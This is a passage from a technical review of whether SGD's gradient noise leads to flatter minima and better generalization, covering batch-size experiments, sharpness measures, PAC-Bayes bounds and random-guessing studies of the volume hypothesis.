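The two versions predict the same behaviour. If the noise has unit strength in every direction, the long-run probability of a weight setting is proportional to exp(−2nL(w)/g) in Smith and Le's units and exp(−2L(w)/T) in the other units. Since g is about nT, the exponents are approximately equal. A tenfold increase in n raises the noise scale tenfold, but it also makes every barrier in the summed loss ten times as high. These effects cancel except for the −1 in n/B − 1, which corrects for sampling without replacement.

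Smith and Le use their formula to predict which batch size gives the best test accuracy. In their Bayesian argument, a good solution balances a low summed loss against a wide basin, and one value of g gives the best balance. Keeping g at that value as n grows means increasing B in proportion to n, or reducing η. A larger training set should therefore need weaker noise, as measured by η/B. In a network with 800 hidden units trained on MNIST, the best batch size increased with n, and was proportional to n above about 20,000 examples.

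This result doesn't support the idea that more data makes SGD's noise stronger. If anything, a batch size that works best for a small training set may produce too much noise for a large one.

In the average-loss version, η/B is the natural measure of noise. In *Width of Minima Reached by Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues found that this ratio strongly influenced test error across several networks and datasets, and suggested that it does so by controlling the width of the final minimum. The ratio fully describes the noise only at small learning rates, which Smith and colleagues explain must stay well below 2 divided by the largest Hessian eigenvalue. With very large batches, no usable learning rate is high enough to keep η/B constant.

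### When noise leads to sharper solutions

The first section mentioned a deep linear model in which label noise can drive SGD towards sharpness. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, the starting point is an approximation in which SGD minimizes

L(w) + (η/4) × (average squared length of the batch gradient)

At a solution the full gradient is zero, so the second term measures only how much the batch gradients fluctuate. Among equally good solutions, SGD is therefore biased toward the one where these gradients fluctuate least, which may not be the flattest.

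Sharpness and fluctuation differ when a network has several outputs with unequal label noise. Sharpness, measured here by the trace of the Hessian, counts the sensitivity of every output equally, while fluctuation scales each output's sensitivity by the variance of its noise. SGD can therefore reduce the fluctuation by making the noisier outputs less sensitive to the network's weights, even if the less noisy ones become much more sensitive.

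When a two-layer linear network must copy two independent inputs of equal variance to two outputs, SGD selects the flattest solution if the label noise is equally strong in both outputs. If the noise's standard deviation is ten times as large in one output as in the other, the formula gives a trace 2.3 times the minimum. If it is a hundred times as large, the trace is about 18 times the minimum. Noise can't differ between outputs when there is only one, so the result is compatible with the drift towards flatness that Damian and colleagues proved.

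Sharpness also increased as the noise became more unequal in experiments with small nonlinear networks, including a transformer, with both squared error and cross-entropy. In the linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch descent stopped the increase, which confirms that mini-batch noise caused it. The analysis assumes a small learning rate and describes where SGD ends, not how long it takes to get there. The paper leaves open whether larger learning rates would suppress the sharpening.

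This model weakens the claim that a longer, noisier run must end in a flatter region. Adding examples from the same source doesn't change the balance of noise between outputs, but it can make the noise harder to memorize, so the noise affects training for longer. If the noise is unequal across outputs, the extra time could take the weights to a sharper solution. The paper suggests that language data may have unequal noise, since common function words are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs.

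### What batch-size experiments measure

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, defend the link between noise and flatness with a different measure of sharpness. They divide the curvature of the loss by the Fisher information, which measures how much a weight change alters the network's predicted probabilities. The exact measure stays the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the network's outputs. The practical version, which uses only the diagonals of the curvature and Fisher matrices, stays only approximately the same.

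They trained networks with η = 0.01, for 20 epochs on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Batch size | Fisher-based sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 388 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 128 | 12,285 | 98.1% |
| MNIST | 512 | 71,656 | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 128,412 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 386,247 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 802,797 | 76.6% |

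Smaller batches gave flatter solutions on both datasets, as expected from all three theories. However, all runs on a given dataset lasted the same number of epochs, so runs with batches of 32 took 16 times as many steps as runs with batches of 512. The extra steps may explain much of the difference on MNIST. After five epochs, or about 9,400 steps, one run with batches of 32 had a sharpness of 15,232. Runs with batches of 128 had an average sharpness of 12,285 at the end of training, after about as many steps. This comparison is rough because the learning rate may have differed between the two points.

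Extra steps are a less likely explanation on CIFAR-10. In a run with batches of 128, sharpness rose from 308,825 after 5 epochs to 386,314 after 30, so training for longer did not make the solution flatter.

The paper's theory is weaker than its measurements. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that, in their approximation, the probability of ending in a basin depends only on the ordinary Hessian, and that they introduce the Fisher information by rewriting the formula. They also say their bound on the gap between training and test loss shows that flatter solutions generalize better, but sharpness is in the denominator, so a sharper solution would get a smaller bound.

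The CIFAR-10 results also show that flatter solutions can be less accurate. Batches of 128 led to solutions three times as sharp as batches of 32 did, yet their test accuracy was three percentage points higher. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the noise at batch size 32, which they think kept the network from converging within 30 epochs. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 with batches of 128 reduced both sharpness and accuracy more than using the smaller batches did. Sharpness fell to 95,287, the lowest value they recorded on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell to 60.9%.

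## Do flatter solutions generalize better?

The last claim in the chain is that flatter solutions perform better on new data. The CIFAR-10 results at the end of the previous section show that this claim has exceptions, but there are good reasons to expect a link between flatness and generalization.

### Why tolerance to weight changes might help

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe because its weights need less precision. A counting argument shows why a short description helps generalization. A network with a true error rate of 10% has a chance of 0.9^10,000, or about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸, of fitting 10,000 random examples perfectly. At most 2^1,000 networks, or about 10³⁰¹, have a 1,000-bit description. The chance that any of them has a true error rate of at least 10% and still fits all the examples is therefore at most about 10⁻¹⁵⁷.

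With 2,000-bit descriptions there are about 10⁶⁰² candidates, and the argument no longer gives a guarantee. Doubling the number of examples restores it. More data can therefore compensate for the longer description that a sharper minimum needs.

Another reason is that a flatter solution can keep training inputs farther from the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier switches from one answer to another. For a linear classifier whose weight vector has length 1, and an input of length R at distance m from the boundary, the smallest weight change that flips the answer has length m/R. If every weight change up to length 0.1 leaves the answer intact and R is 10, the input must lie at least 1 away from the boundary. New inputs less than 1 away from that input will then get the same answer. In a deep network the relationship is looser, because most weights act on internal features rather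 than directly on the input.

### A bound that joins distance, flatness and n

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used the PAC-Bayes theorem to calculate guarantees of this kind. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The theorem applies to a noisy network, which draws its weights at random from a distribution Q before each prediction. It compares Q with a prior P, a distribution chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − p over the choice of training set,

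true error ≤ training error + √{[KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/p)] / [2(n − 1)]}

Both errors are for the noisy network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how much Q differs from P and corresponds to the description length.

Let P add Gaussian noise of size σ to the starting weights w₀, and let Q add the same noise to the trained weights w. The starting weights are a legitimate centre for P because they don't depend on the data. The divergence is then ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²), so the main term inside the square root, before halving, is about

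‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²n)

For a distance of 10 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000. With 500 examples, the main term is 10 and the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. With 50,000 examples, the main term falls to 0.1 and the logarithm adds almost nothing, so the gap between training and true error is at most about √0.05, or 0.22. If the noisy network makes no training errors, a tighter form of the theorem limits its true error to 9.5%.

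Flatness enters through σ. A large σ shrinks the bound, but only a flat solution keeps its training error low under that much noise. Near a minimum, the noise raises the loss by about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, tr(H). If r is the largest rise that the training error can tolerate, σ² can be at most 2r/tr(H), and the main term becomes

‖w − w₀‖² tr(H)/(4rn)

With a hundred times more data, the guarantee therefore stays the same if either the distance grows tenfold or the trace grows a hundredfold. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments with clean labels, a hundredfold increase in data typically multiplied the distance by 3.2 to 6.3, and so its square by 10 to 40. By this formula, the trace could also become 2.5 to 10 times as large without weakening the guarantee.

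Dziugaite and Roy tested the approach on 55,000 MNIST images, with digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. They trained fully connected networks with SGD, then adjusted the weights and a separate noise level for each weight to minimize the bound.

| Hidden layers | Labels | Test error without noise | KL divergence | Bound on the noisy network's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | correct | 1.8% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
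| Two of 1,200 units | correct | 1.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units | random | 50.8% | 201,131 | above 100% |

The second network has 2.4 million weights, so an error bound of 22.3% from 55,000 examples is an achievement, even though the noisy network's measured error was about 3.5%. The random-label network fitted over 99% of its training set, but the region of good solutions around it was too small or too distant to give a useful bound.

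These results show that regions of low training error surround the solutions found with correct labels, but not that flatness causes the low test error. An upper bound on the test error can fall while the test error stays the same, and it applies to the noisy network rather than the one that SGD produced.

Ahmed and colleagues also derive a PAC-Bayes bound, but they absorb the squared distance from initialization into a constant, so their bound can't describe a trade-off between moving farther from initialization and finding a flatter solution.

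### The batch-size experiments

The modern interest in flat minima owes much to Keskar and colleagues. They trained six networks with batches of 256 and with batches holding 10% of the training set, using the optimizer Adam, until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss. Each weight wᵢ could change by at most 0.001(|wᵢ| + 1). Their measure is

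100 × (highest loss in the box − L)/(1 + L)

where L is the loss at the solution. The table gives averages over five runs for four of the networks.

| Network | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.2 | 205 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 8.7 | 925 | 89.2% | 87.3% |
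| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 30 | 259 | 49.6% | 46.5% |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 13 | 422 | 63.1% | 57.8% |

In each case the large batch gave a sharper and less accurate solution, but the increase in sharpness was a poor predictor of the drop in accuracy. On MNIST, large batches multiplied sharpness by about 170 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. In the shallow CIFAR-100 network, they multiplied sharpness by about 9 and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

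Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around the sharp solutions rose steeply only within a subspace with about 5% of the dimensions. When they switched from small to large batches partway through training, an early switch still gave sharp, inaccurate solutions, while a late one gave flatter and more accurate ones.

An appendix to the same paper contains a result that fits the account less well. Randomly flipping, rotating and shifting the training images removed the large-batch accuracy deficit on the deep CIFAR-100 network, which reached 65.9% with large batches and 63.1% with small ones. The large-batch solution was still not flat, with a sharpness of 271.

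The longer large-batch runs by Hoffer and colleagues, described in the first section, show that the original comparison can't isolate the effect of flatness. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) also describes ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 and no loss of accuracy, after changes to the learning rate.

### The same network can be flat or sharp

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. As described in the first section, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged but can alter its sharpness enormously.

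The smallest example is a network with two layers of one weight each, u and v, that outputs v·max(0, ux). Its only training example is x = 1 with correct answer 1, and the loss is half the squared error. For positive u, the loss equals ½(uv − 1)². It is zero wherever uv = 1, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues 0 and u² + v².

- At (1, 1) the largest eigenvalue is 2.
- At (10, 0.1) it is 100.01, though the outputs are identical for every input.

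Basin volume is no better as a measure of flatness. With a threshold of 0.02, the basin contains all positive u and v whose product lies between 0.8 and 1.2. This strip narrows as u grows, but its area is infinite. Both solutions lie in the strip, so they have the same basin volume. Dinh and colleagues proved that every non-trivial minimum of a network with one hidden ReLU layer has infinite volume in this sense.

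The highest loss within a fixed radius also fails as a measure of sharpness. At (0.001, 1,000), reducing u by 0.001 makes it zero, so the network outputs zero and the loss rises to ½. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample for another of Keskar and colleagues' measures, which takes the highest loss within a random subspace. They could construct one when they allowed the weights to be rewritten as a direction and a separate scale, a common technique.

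This argument shows that sharp solutions can generalize well, but it doesn't show that flat ones can generalize badly. It also leaves open whether flatness predicts test error among the solutions that SGD finds. The example suggests why SGD might avoid (10, 0.1). Under gradient descent with very small steps, u² − v² stays constant, so training from small weights of similar size ends near (1, 1). Reaching (10, 0.1) would require starting where u² − v² is about 100. With larger steps, the weights wouldn't stay at (10, 0.1) even if they started nearby, because the curvature there is too high. At η = 0.1, for example, it exceeds the stability limit of 2/η = 20.

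The reply supports the claim that flatter solutions generalize better, but only for runs with similar scales. Real experiments compare networks with different learning rates, weight decay and normalization, all of which can affect scale, so a fair comparison needs a measure of flatness that doesn't change under rescaling.

### Correlations across hundreds of networks

Early surveys of trained networks supported the idea that flatter solutions generalize better. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison by Jiang and colleagues of more than 40 possible predictors of generalization, in which sharpness measures performed best. That study used small image datasets and convolutional networks without ResNet-style skip connections. Critics later objected that its method of averaging could hide cases where a predictor failed.

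In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested newer models with adaptive sharpness. This measure lets each weight change by at most a fraction ρ of its own size. In the two-weight example with ρ = 0.1, the output can rise from 1 to 1.21 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the two solutions are equally sharp. They also computed a version that normalizes the network's outputs, because otherwise a classifier can lower its sharpness just by becoming more confident.

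They compared the models' rankings by sharpness and by test error using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher test error minus the share in which it has the lower. A value of 1 would mean that flatter models always do better, and −1 that they always do worse.

Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, sharpness did not predict which classified ImageNet best. On altered test sets, such as sketches of the same objects, flatter models consistently did worse.

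The study's language models came from 50 fine-tuning runs of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. On one test of unusual sentences, their error ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation between error and sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

Many of the large models hadn't fitted their training data completely, so their sharpness might reflect the remaining slope of the loss instead of its curvature. To rule this out, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, flatter models generalized better. Across all the ResNets, τ was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers, it fell as low as −0.68.

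Learning rate explains part of this pattern. Higher rates gave flatter solutions in both types of network. When training starts from random weights, a higher rate often improves generalization too, so flatness and accuracy rise together. In fine-tuning, a high rate can damage useful pretrained features, and the flatter solutions then do worse on unfamiliar data. Flatness may therefore predict test error only when the learning rate also predicts it.

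The right definition of sharpness also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. The coefficients (3, 0, 0, 0) are therefore flatter than (1, 1, 1, 1) on average, with a sum of 3 against 4, but sharper in the worst case, with a largest value of 3 against 1. The average-case measure suits sparse targets, which depend on few inputs, and the worst-case measure suits targets that depend on many. In 200 models trained on a sparse target, the average-case measure correlated with test loss, with a τ of about 0.8.

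Newer papers propose other measures of sharpness. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a strong correlation between its measure and generalization. Ahmed and colleagues report that their Fisher-based sharpness tracks generalization on MNIST and CIFAR-10 while the ordinary trace does not, despite the exceptions on CIFAR-10 described in the previous section. A measure that works on small image datasets may still fail on fine-tuned transformers, where adaptive sharpness failed.

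### Flat solutions that only memorize

Even if some sharp solutions generalize well, whether the flattest ones reliably generalize well depends on small details of the network, as Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*.

Their task is a version of sparse parity in which each input has d values of 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. In experiments with d = 30 and 100 training examples, they trained two-layer ReLU networks with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights.

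| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM's solution generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | yes | yes |
| With bias terms | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalization | yes | yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | no | yes |

A bias is a constant added to a unit's input. With biases, a network can use a separate hidden unit for each training example, where each unit outputs zero on every other input. Such a network fits the training set and outputs zero everywhere else.

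The memorizing network is also as flat as any solution can be. For squared error at an exact fit, the trace is twice the average squared length of the output gradients gᵢ. Suppose one unit responds to an example, with activation h and output weight v. Then

‖gᵢ‖² = v²(d + 1) + h²

Fitting the label requires |vh| = 1, so this sum is at least 2√(d + 1). The memorizing network reaches this minimum on every example, and so does a network with four units, one for each combination of the first two values, which classifies every possible input correctly. For d = 30, both networks have a trace of about 22.3, so they are equally flat by this measure.

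The memorizing network remains as flat as possible when it gets more data, but its error hardly falls. With n examples, it gets a fraction 1 − n/2ᵈ of all inputs wrong, so with d = 30 even a million examples leave it with an error above 99.9%.

Without biases, a unit that responds to an input outputs zero when that input is negated. It responds to about half of all inputs, so it can't single out one example. Wen and colleagues proved that, once n is at least of order d log d, all the flattest solutions of this network have an error of at most order d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. A lazy network needs at least order d² examples to learn the same task.

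In the network with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but SAM's solution generalized much worse, and its test performance declined further after 4,000 epochs. With simplified layer normalization, which rescales the hidden activations to a fixed length, SAM generalized almost perfectly. Equally flat solutions that memorize the training data also exist in that network, so something other than flatness must have led SAM to one that generalizes. The networks are small and the task is artificial, but the proofs refute a general rule that the flattest solutions generalize.

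### When training and test minima lie apart

A more specific explanation says that flatness matters because the training loss and the test loss have their minima in slightly different places. Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, made this precise. Let s be the displacement from a training minimum to a nearby test minimum, and let C be the Hessian of the test loss at the test minimum. A network at the training minimum then has

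test loss ≈ (test loss at the test minimum) + ½sᵀCs

The last term is the shift-curvature. With a displacement of 0.1, it is 0.005 if the curvature along s is 1 and 0.02 if the curvature is 4. Curvature along eigenvectors of C that are perpendicular to s adds nothing to it. This could help explain why overall sharpness predicts test error so poorly. But the direction of s is unknown during training, so the cautious strategy is to reduce curvature in every direction.

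Shift-curvature also avoids the rescaling objection. If rescaling makes a weight ten times larger, the displacement in that direction grows tenfold and the curvature falls a hundredfold, so the curvature times the squared displacement stays the same.

Bradley and colleagues tested the formula on two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet10, trained on CIFAR-10 at a range of temperatures. They continued training from each SGD solution with very little noise, once on the training set and once on the test set, to find the minimum of each loss. The formula approximately predicted the test loss at the training minimum. Higher temperatures lowered both the curvature along the line between the minima and the shift-curvature. The length of the displacement rose with temperature in VGG16 and fell in ResNet10.

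The method probably overestimates the share of test loss that comes from displacement. A network trained on the 10,000 test images can memorize them, which makes the loss at the test minimum very low, so the shift-curvature accounts for most of the remaining test loss.

More training data should bring the minima closer together. Bradley and colleagues assume that they are close when the datasets are large enough, but they did not vary n. A simple model gives an expected rate. Suppose the test loss equals the training loss plus a small constant slope g, which comes from chance differences between the samples. In one dimension with curvature c, the minimum moves by g/c, and the shift-curvature is

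½c(g/c)² = g²/(2c)

Sampling error in an average shrinks as 1/√n, so with a very large test set, g falls tenfold when n grows a hundredfold. At a fixed curvature, the displacement also falls tenfold and the penalty falls a hundredfold. With a finite test set, some displacement remains no matter how large n gets, because the test set has sampling error too.

Under the same formula, greater curvature reduces the penalty if g stays fixed, because the minimum moves less. Flatness therefore helps only if the displacement grows slowly enough as curvature falls. In VGG16, the displacement grew at higher temperatures, but the fall in curvature outweighed it.

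In this model, a network trained on more data can be sharper than one trained on less and still have a lower test loss. The PAC-Bayes bound also allows this. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only models trained on the same data, because a different training set has a different loss surface. Their correlations therefore don't establish what a difference in flatness means between models trained on different amounts of data, which is the comparison Fan and colleagues make.

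## Is gradient noise needed to find solutions that generalize?

According to the account, gradient noise lets SGD search for flat solutions, and more data gives it longer to search. Researchers have tested whether this search is needed by replacing SGD with random guessing on tiny training sets and by using bigger batches to reduce the noise on very large ones.

### Volume in many dimensions

The volume hypothesis explains generalization without giving gradient noise a special role. The hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more of weight space than those that generalize badly. If so, almost any method of fitting the data will find a solution that generalizes well.

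Volume differences can be huge because doubling a region's width in each of N directions multiplies its volume by 2ᴺ. With 100 directions, that is a factor of about 10³⁰. A region only 1% wider in each of 10,000 directions has about 10⁴³ times the volume. A region can also be wider in some directions and still have less volume. If it is twice as wide in 100 directions but 10% narrower in 1,000 others, its volume is smaller by a factor of more than 10¹⁵.

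The hypothesis concerns the total volume of good solutions, which can be large even if each basin is small. Fan and colleagues make this point about their own measurements of single basins. Because rescaling can make raw volumes infinite, researchers often measure volume as the probability that randomly drawn weights land in a region.

A simple model shows how training data can select networks that generalize even when no optimizer adjusts the weights. Suppose one in 1,000 random networks classifies 99% of inputs correctly and the rest classify half correctly. A procedure called Guess and Check draws random networks until one fits all n training examples. A good network fits them with probability 0.99ⁿ and a bad one with probability 1/2ⁿ.

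| Training examples | Chance that the network found is good | Expected test accuracy | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 51% | 31 |
| 10 | 48% | 74% | 532 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99% | 1,221 |

More training data improves the result because networks that generalize poorly rarely fit all 20 training examples. If networks that generalize well were rarer, the procedure would need more examples and many more guesses.

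### Networks found by guessing

Chiang, Ni and colleagues tried Guess and Check on real images in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). They used 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and LeNet networks with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Such a network can fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so solutions that generalize badly do exist. The guessed networks still generalized much better than linear models, and about as well as networks trained by SGD to a similar loss.

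Matching the loss was essential to that result. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, enlarging its weights lowers the cross-entropy without changing its predictions. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalized each layer's weights before computing the loss, then compared networks whose losses fell within the same narrow range. They acknowledge that SGD would do much better than guessing without this matching, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

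Guessing is feasible only for very few examples. A random function fits n two-class examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, so finding one that fits takes about 65,000 attempts for 16 examples and 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes, 30 examples would take about 10³⁰ attempts. The number of attempts also grows exponentially for random networks, though they aren't the same as random functions.

For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used two other gradient-free methods. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries points near the best solution so far. Both found solutions that generalized about as well as SGD's. Chiang and colleagues note that these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis. A local search doesn't necessarily find solutions in proportion to their volume, but its success suggests that gradients aren't essential.

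An earlier experiment in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* supports the same conclusion. VGG13, an image classifier, generalized far better than a linear model under all 11 gradient-based methods and both non-gradient methods tested, though some methods did better than others.

### What SGD adds to the architecture

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the similar test accuracy of SGD and guessing in an earlier study depended on poor starting weights. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialization, which scales each layer's weights according to the layer's size, SGD reached 96.3%.

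The larger starting weights give large outputs. As soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss and its gradients become tiny, so SGD almost stops while some images are still close to the decision boundary. The scale doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change which class the ReLU networks in this test predict.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by random guessing that already fitted the 16 training images perfectly. In almost all cases, further training improved test accuracy. The solutions SGD tends to reach must therefore occupy a small part of the volume of weight space that fits these images, contrary to the strong form of the volume hypothesis.

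To separate the effect of SGD from that of architecture, Peleg and Hein varied the width and depth of three kinds of network, using up to 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD, but networks found by guessing weights had about the same accuracy at most widths. The probability that guessed weights fit the training images didn't change with width either. Peleg and Hein conclude that SGD causes the benefit of width. Guessed networks generalized worse as depth increased, while networks trained with SGD got worse or stayed about the same, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture.

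Chiang and colleagues had reported that increasing width also helped guessing. The disagreement comes partly from how each study normalizes the loss. Peleg and Hein divide a network's output by its greatest measured sensitivity to the input, which reflects the distance from the decision boundary more closely than dividing by the size of the weights. With this normalization, wider guessed networks are less accurate than narrower ones at the same loss.

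In theory, width and depth also have opposite effects on how well Guess and Check generalizes. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied how to recover a simple matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries, using a product of several weight matrices. They proved that as width grows, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights without looking at the data. As depth grows, it approaches perfect generalization, provided the network has no nonlinearities and its random weights are suitably normalized. Gradient descent generalized well in all their experiments.

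Neither study shows that gradient noise is the reason SGD does better than guessing. Alexander and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent, which has no gradient noise. Peleg and Hein used batches of two, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of noise from the effects of gradients and starting weights. Testing the effect of noise requires comparing small-batch with full-batch gradient descent.

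### Does the advantage of training shrink with more data?

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) made this comparison in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, while extending the guessing experiments to 600 images. Direct guessing would have been impossible, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm moves through weight space, and the more often it has visited a combination, the less likely it is to accept a move there. The correction needed to make it visit all combinations about equally often gives an estimate of their relative volumes.

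They restricted every weight to 1 or −1 to make the calculation feasible. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, and the longest run took 645 hours. The table gives the smallest network's test accuracy on ten-class MNIST. "Typical random fit" means the most common accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training set.

| Training images | Typical random fit | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training |
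|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The gap between full-batch training and a random fit fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Across three architectures and two datasets, the gap generally shrank with more data, though not at every step. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that architecture accounts for more of generalization as the training set grows. They also found that the test accuracies of random fits clustered more tightly with more training images.

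Error rates support this conclusion less strongly. For the network in the table, with 30 images the random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. Compared with mini-batch training, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Whether the optimizer's relative advantage shrinks with more images therefore depends on the batch size.

Full-batch training had the higher average accuracy in 16 of the 18 combinations of network, dataset and training-set size. Many differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and all runs used the Adam optimizer with the same learning rate. Even so, the results provide no evidence that gradient noise explains why training beats random sampling in these networks.

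Pakman and colleagues wanted to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used simulated molecular motion to estimate the volume of solutions at each level of performance. On four tasks, the most common solutions with low training loss performed as well as those SGD found, or better. The advantage was smaller in wider networks.

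Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues used more. The shrinking gap fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. With 600 images, full-batch training still beat the typical random fit by 5.4 to 13.5 points, and the binary weights make a direct comparison with ordinary networks difficult.

### Training without repeating examples

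At the large end of the scale, a training set can be so big that the network sees each example only once. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared such single-pass training with repeated training on smaller sets. They used three tasks:

- GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on the C4 collection of web text. The repeated set had about 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.
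- ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images. The repeated set had 50,000 images.
- ConvNext-T, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet. The repeated set had 128,000 images. The "single-pass" runs in fact lasted ten epochs, with random crops and flips to vary the images.

Vyas and colleagues found that when training repeated the data, large batches reduced the test loss faster at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower loss. In single-pass training, large batches had a lower loss throughout when compared at the same number of steps. They conclude that gradient noise doesn't help single-pass training, and that the only advantage of small batches there is that each step takes less compute.

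A larger batch also uses more data per step, so the repeated runs differ in more than gradient noise. With GPT-2-small's sequences of 2,048 tokens, a run goes through 100 million tokens in about 760 steps with batches of 64 and in about 95 steps with batches of 512. At the same step, the large-batch run has made eight times as many passes through its data, and this repetition may explain some of its later disadvantage.

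The single-pass result is a problem for the account because the benefit of noise disappeared. If noise became more useful as n grew, it should help most when new examples never run out and the network can't eliminate the noise by memorizing them. However, Vyas and colleagues measured test loss rather than flatness, so noise could still have led to flatter solutions that performed no better.

### Do noisy and quiet runs follow the same path?

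Vyas and colleagues propose that in single-pass training, all batch sizes follow nearly the same "golden path", with small batches merely adding random deviations. Alternatively, large batches could do better because they lead to different, better solutions.

A model with one weight shows what this would mean. Let the loss be ½hw², and let each gradient contain a random error ξ with average zero. An SGD step gives

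w ← (1 − ηh)w − ηξ

The error averages to zero, so the average position of many noisy runs is exactly the same as gradient descent's. Their expected loss is higher than gradient descent's by ½h times the variance of w. With η = 0.1 and h = 1, this excess shrinks by 19% per step once the noise is removed, so 99% of it is gone after 22 steps. Vyas and colleagues prove the corresponding result for quadratic losses with any number of weights.

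They looked for the same rapid recovery in real networks. After 2,880 steps of training GPT-2-small, they increased the batch size from 64 to 512. The loss fell sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used batches of 512 from the start, shifted in time. ResNet-18 behaved similarly, but the curves matched without a shift. Reducing the batch size raised the loss to a noisier curve.

Two networks can reach similar losses with different solutions, so the researchers also compared the networks' predictions. They used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1. After the noise dropped, the distance between a formerly noisy network and a low-noise one was nearly the same as the distance between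 two low-noise networks with different random starts.

This is good evidence that the runs learned similar functions, but it doesn't show that they reached similar weights. Vyas and colleagues explicitly leave the path through weight space for later work. Their proof also can't show whether noise favours flat regions, because it assumes a quadratic loss, which has the same curvature everywhere. The two-solution example of Wu, Ma and E shows that the golden path can fail when curvature varies.

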